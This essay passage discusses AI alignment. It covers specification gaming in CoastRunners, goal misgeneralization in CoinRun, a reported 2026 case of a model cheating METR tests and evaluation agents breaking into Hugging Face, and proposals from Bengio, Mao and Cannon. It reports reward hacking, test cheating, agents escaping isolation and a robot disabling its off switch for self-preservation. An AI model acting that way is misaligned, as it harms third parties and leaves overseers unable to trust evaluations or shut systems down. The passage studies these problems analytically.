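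MIRI acknowledges that Bostrom's argument depends on the assumption that a mismatch between what programmers intend and what they build won't necessarily incapacitate the machine. If mistakes about goals usually left machines helpless, the reassuring conclusion would be roughly right, whatever the truth about consciousness. Researchers have tested this assumption on systems that nobody would suspect of self-awareness.

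### The boat that kept circling

In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players understand that the point is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for making progress. The researchers had assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well.

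Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way around the course. The agent never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% higher than human players.

Suppose a boat that races properly hits 40 targets in two minutes, at one point each, and a boat that circles hits three targets every five seconds. The circling boat gets 72 points in the same two minutes. The learning worked, but the researchers had chosen the wrong measure.

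Researchers call this *specification gaming*, which means doing well by the stated measure without doing what its designers wanted. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use the broader term *goal misspecification* for cases where a goal allows interpretations that people didn't intend. They compare it to how people with enough at stake work hard to satisfy the letter of the law but not its spirit.

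The agent pursued its mistaken goal competently, steering accurately and timing its turns to the targets. It had no plausible self-awareness, and a burning boat was a problem for it only if the fire lowered its score. So a system can skilfully pursue something its makers didn't want without being self-aware or trying to preserve itself.

This conflict was still mild, because the agent never tried to stop anyone from switching it off. It couldn't have learned to, since the game had no off switch. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) bases a different reassuring argument on such limits. It argues that a program's goals mean nothing outside its *search space*, the set of moves its designers let it consider. A chess program can't plan to hurt its opponent, because hurting someone isn't a chess move.

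That is true of an ordinary chess program, and it explains why the boat was harmless. But the post also concedes that if someone taught chess to a military drone that could identify and kill combatants, nobody should be surprised if it killed its opponent. On this argument, people are safe because a program can do few things, not because it is indifferent. That offers little reassurance about agents that can write software and use the internet.

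### The agent that ran past the coin

The boat's designers could have fixed its behaviour by giving points for finishing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues showed that an agent can go wrong even when the reward is correct. They used CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin, which is what they wanted it to do.

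During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skills but was using them to reach the wrong place. The robot that learned to go right along the corridor instead of looking for coffee was a hypothetical version of this agent.

In training, the reward couldn't distinguish between two habits:

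| Habit | Reward with the coin at the right end | Reward with the coin on a side ledge |
|---|---|---|
| Seek the coin | 1 | 1 |
| Run to the right end | 1 | 0 |

Every training level was like the first column, so nothing in training favoured seeking the coin over running right. The agent learned a habit that worked, and the difference showed only when the researchers moved the coin. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it later. A careful check of the boat's scoring rule might have revealed the problem, but the same check would not have helped with CoinRun because its rule was correct.

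Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did better when they moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels. This remedy is easy once someone has thought of it, but with a more complicated goal, such as being helpful to patients, designers may not know which things have always gone together in training.

CoinRun is also relevant to Boden's claim that a computer's goals always come from some person's. The researchers' purposes explain why the agent pursued anything, but not why it pursued the end of the level, which no one had wanted. The agent went there even though, as Boden could point out, it surely didn't care about getting there.

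### Cheating in 2026

Both agents were simple programs in toy worlds, but much more capable systems now show related behaviour. In June 2026, METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated in its tests. METR didn't consider its estimates of the model's abilities robust. Cheating makes such estimates hard to interpret, because counting a cheated task as a success may overrate the model, and counting it as a failure may underrate it.

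In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation scored them rather than stealing the answers.

The boat could raise its score only by driving around a lagoon, but these agents could affect a real company even though they were supposed to be isolated. That is a serious problem for the argument that a program's goals can't lead it outside the space its designers gave it.

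These agents are a less clean test than the boat, because language models may well have some kind of self-model, which could have helped them work together. METR also had to infer their motives from what they did and wrote, and a model's stated reasons can be misleading. Still, the main motive METR identified was neither malice nor survival. Boden and Harvey could reasonably blame OpenAI for the break-in, but that wouldn't protect Hugging Face from another one.

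### Removing agency

If a system can cause trouble just by pursuing the wrong goal, one remedy is to build systems that don't pursue goals. Bengio and colleagues propose a *Scientist AI*, which would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Its answers would be probabilities, and it would track its own uncertainty to avoid overconfidence.

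Bengio and colleagues want people to use the Scientist AI for scientific research, for making safer AI systems, and as a guardrail for AI agents. Suppose the coffee robot proposes to run through a nursery with a full cup. The Scientist AI might put the chance of scalding a child at 2%. If the household has set the limit at 0.1%, the guardrail blocks the plan. The Scientist AI isn't rewarded for the coffee arriving on time, so it has no incentive to distort its estimate.

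They also expect this system to become safer as it gets more computing power. Its training objective has a single best solution, which is to give the correct probabilities, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. More computing power can make an agent with the wrong goal worse. For example, a more capable agent steering the boat would only have been better at circling.

A system that only answers questions can still affect the world. If it publicly predicts that a candidate will lose an election, her supporters may stay at home and make the prediction come true. A system rewarded for correct predictions might then learn to make self-fulfilling ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. This should remove the incentive, but the answer then describes a slightly different world from the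 one in which people read it.

It may also be easy to turn the Scientist AI into part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues point out that predictions can be turned into designs for experiments. Someone could likewise ask the Scientist AI which sequence of movements is most likely to produce coffee, then use its answers to control a robot's motors. The combined machine would pursue a goal even though the predictor still wouldn't. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that society may build powerful agents anyway, and that some people may deliberately release ones that preserve themselves. A guardrail wouldn't protect anyone from an agent if the agent's operator hadn't installed it.

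A guardrail also needs a definition of harm. If that definition omits wet floors, the guardrail will let the robot make its 20 cups. The boat had the same problem, but the guardrail's version is probably less dangerous because the guardrail isn't searching for gaps in its own rules, though an agent it supervises might be.

Bengio and colleagues want the system to understand dangerous agents well enough to predict them, and their proposal doesn't depend on making it ignorant of itself or of other AI systems. They want to take away its pursuit of goals, which is the one trait that the boat and the agents at Hugging Face seem to have shared.

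### Removing the interest in survival

Another proposal would let a machine keep its goals but stop it from valuing its own existence. Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, calls self-preservation the root of misalignment, and argues that a safe superintelligence would have to be indifferent to whether it continues. Mao defines this with an equation:

U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′)

Here *s* and *s′* are situations that differ only in whether the system is running. *G* measures how well a situation serves the system's final goal, and *U* measures how much the system prefers that situation. If the equation holds, the system values staying on exactly as much as staying on helps its goal, and places no extra value on existing.

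Suppose the coffee robot will deliver a cup worth 1 if it stays on and nothing if it is switched off. A robot indifferent to its own survival prefers staying on by 1, and a robot with a survival drive worth a further 0.3 prefers it by 1.3. Once the coffee has arrived, the first robot's preference falls to 0 and the second's to 0.3, so only the robot with the survival drive would still object to being switched off.

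Russell's coffee robot therefore already meets Mao's definition, although it would disable its off switch to get the coffee. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expects the same of any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set its own subgoals.

Mao acknowledges that a system that fits the definition would have no self-interested motive for deceiving people, but could still have a motive that comes from its goal. In Mao's example, an indifferent system that preserves human knowledge would support a better successor, but might resist a shutdown it considered unjustified.

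Mao therefore also proposes that designers reward the system separately for each task, so that it gains nothing by being around for the next one, and reward it for being easy to replace. These measures could help in some cases. But rewarding each race separately wouldn't have stopped the boat from circling, and a system with a long task would still have a reason to avoid shutdown until it finished.

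Another measure would forbid the system from treating its own existence as something it could change in its plans. Mao notes that a capable system might get around this by planning for "task continuity" or "resource availability" instead. This system would be like the robot that protects unit 7 without realizing that it is unit 7. To close the loophole, designers would have to forbid planning about anything correlated with the system's survival, whatever it is called. That could rule out much ordinary planning, such as keeping the power on in a hospital that also houses the system.

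It is also unclear how the indifference would last. A system that valued being indifferent would have a reason to resist changes that might make it less so, which would reintroduce goal preservation. Mao answers that people should build the indifference in and monitor it from outside, without relying on the system to value it. Mao acknowledges that it is an open problem whether the indifference would survive as the system became more capable or modified itself.

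The evidence so far is about language. Mao based the proposal on psychological accounts of how people think when they no longer value their own future, but left out the suffering. Mao then scored 600 AI-written texts for signs of that outlook. Training a model on 500 synthetic examples shifted all five scores in the expected direction. But 300 texts from Claude models prompted to write with that outlook had all scored zero for protecting the self and for attachment to goals, so those two scores couldn't distinguish one Claude model from another.

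Mao also warns that a system might sound calm about being switched off while still preferring to continue. The scores can't rule this out, because they measure how a model writes, not what it does when someone tries to shut it down. A better test would put the trained model through the shutdown and replacement experiments that researchers have already run on other models. Mao recommends this but didn't do it.

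If the proposal worked, a model would not resist being shut down after finishing its task, or being replaced by a successor that would do the job equally well. That would be useful, especially if some models have picked up a human-like fear of ending from their training text. But the boat went wrong without any interest in survival, so self-preservation can't be the cause of all misalignment.

### Making machines more like people

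Cannon, who wrote about the Go machine with Müller, proposes almost the opposite. He thinks most work on alignment treats intelligence as the ability to solve a given problem, and so tries to state the problem correctly. Russell proposes a more sophisticated version of this, in which machines start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. Cannon thinks this would make machines cautious but wouldn't guarantee that they ever understood what people care about. He would rather build machines that see the relevant problem for themselves.

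His argument draws on the enactive view that things matter to an organism because it has to keep itself alive. In outline, it goes:

1. What a being values depends on what is relevant to it.
2. What is relevant to a being depends on what kind of being it is.
3. So what a being values depends on what kind of being it is.
4. Similar beings will therefore have similar values.
5. So the more an AI resembles a human being, the more it will share human values.

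Such an AI would have a body, live in physical and social surroundings, and use tools as extensions of itself. It would have to maintain itself to survive. Cannon hopes it would understand what people mean by a request. An AI that felt at home among people would understand that turning everyone into paperclips is not an acceptable way to make them, and that the point of a boat race is to finish.

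The fourth step is the weak one, because even if values depend on what kind of being someone is, they may depend on other things too. Identical twins, for example, can vote for different parties. Cannon admits that his approach guarantees nothing, since human beings are very similar and have still built nuclear weapons to use against each other. Someone can also understand what matters without acting on it, as students do when they copy an essay despite knowing what the teacher wanted.

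Sharing needs can even cause conflict. Two people stranded with one bottle of water might fight over it because they both value water. A robot that had to maintain itself would need energy and materials, and might compete with people for them. It could also have a real survival drive, which the coffee robot lacks.

Cannon sees a trade-off in making AI more like us, because AI is useful partly as a tireless machine and would lose some of that advantage. A robot that got tired and could think no faster than a person might be fairly safe for those reasons alone. But developers would want to keep AI's speed and the ability to run many copies, and Bengio and colleagues warn that combining superhuman abilities with even ordinary human self-preservation could be seriously dangerous.

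Success would also have a drawback. MIRI points out that if a machine turned out to be conscious, people would have to take its happiness into account. The owner of a coffee robot could no longer switch it off without a second thought if the robot had something to lose.
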